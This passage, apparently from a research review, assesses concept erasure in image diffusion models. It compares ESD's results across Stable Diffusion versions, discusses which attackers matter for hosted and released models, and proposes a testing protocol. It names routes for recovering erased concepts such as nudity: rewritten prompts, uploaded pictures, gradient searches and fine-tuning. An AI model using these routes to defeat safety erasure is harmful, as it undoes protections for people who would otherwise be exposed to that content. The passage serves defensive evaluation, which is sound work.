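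That failure raises a larger problem, because most evidence on robust erasers comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022. The table shows the average share of pictures without the target concept after ESD, across nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes:

| Generator | Denoising steps | Pictures without the concept after ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 50 | 73.30% |
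| SDXL | 30 | 41.60% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | 17.20% |

The figure for the unerased SDXL-Turbo was 17.80%. Xiahou and colleagues attribute ESD's failure there mainly to its reliance on changes across many denoising steps, which a one-step generator doesn't have. They had to adapt ESD themselves as a baseline for their own eraser, so a better adaptation might do better. They tested no robust eraser, but AdvUnlearn, RACE and Receler all build on ESD, so those erasers' results on version 1.4 may not hold for newer generators.

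### Which attacks matter in practice?

Researchers disagree about which attackers an eraser should have to withstand. Kim and colleagues, who developed RACE, argue that attacks on hosted services come mainly through text prompts. On this view, learned embeddings and optimised starting noise matter little in practice, because customers cannot insert either.

The argument is reasonable for a service that accepts only text. It doesn't cover services that let customers upload pictures, which is the access that attacks such as REFORGE use. It also doesn't justify testing only prompts that stay close to the original wording, since a customer can type anything. A host also has other defences, such as filters on prompts and pictures, limits on repeated requests and the power to close accounts, so the relevant test for a host is how much erasure adds to these.

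An attacker who has the released weights can use any kind of attack. Xiahou and colleagues consider this setting too, but they hold that a provider is not responsible for what happens after someone modifies the weights. Even if they are right, the concept is no harder to recover. Fine-tuning takes only minutes, so a developer who claims that erased weights are safe to publish has to test them against fine-tuning.

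If the unerased model is already public, as with Stable Diffusion v1.4, anyone determined to produce the concept can use that instead. Attacks on an erased copy are still useful for research, but the erasure mainly protects people who don't want to see the concept from seeing it by accident. Robustness matters most when a developer publishes the erased weights and keeps the original model private. Attackers then can't use methods that need the original model's predictions, such as P4D or IVO. But keeping the original private may not protect AdvUnlearn if its original text encoder is a public CLIP model.

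| Setting | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Hosted service, text only | Ordinary and rewritten prompts, searches that see only the pictures, prompts optimised on similar public models, and repeated attempts |
| Hosted service that accepts pictures or embeddings | The tests above, plus attacks through each accepted input |
| Released weights, original already public | Ordinary prompts to measure accidental exposure; stronger attacks for research |
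| Released weights, original private | Every route, including gradient searches, starting noise, sampler settings, removed or replaced components, and fine-tuning |

### A short protocol

1. Name the setting and the access that attackers will have. Choose the prompts, detector thresholds and quality limits before testing.
2. Run each attack on the unerased model first. Repair or replace any attack that performs poorly there.
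3. Use standard attacks as a sanity check, then have an independent team design at least one for this eraser. Search the same inputs with and without gradients to check for gradient masking.
4. Increase the search budget until further effort adds little, and give the controls as many attempts as the attack.
5. For attacks that start from a picture, test the unoptimised picture as well, since it may supply the concept. For fine-tuning, compare the learning speed with that for a new concept.
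6. Use at least 300 varied prompts per concept and several seeds. Confirm successes with a second detector and a blind human check.
7. Publish the result for every prompt, seed and attack, together with the combined success rate and its interval.
8. Compare erasers at equal image quality, and repeat the tests on the generator that will be released.
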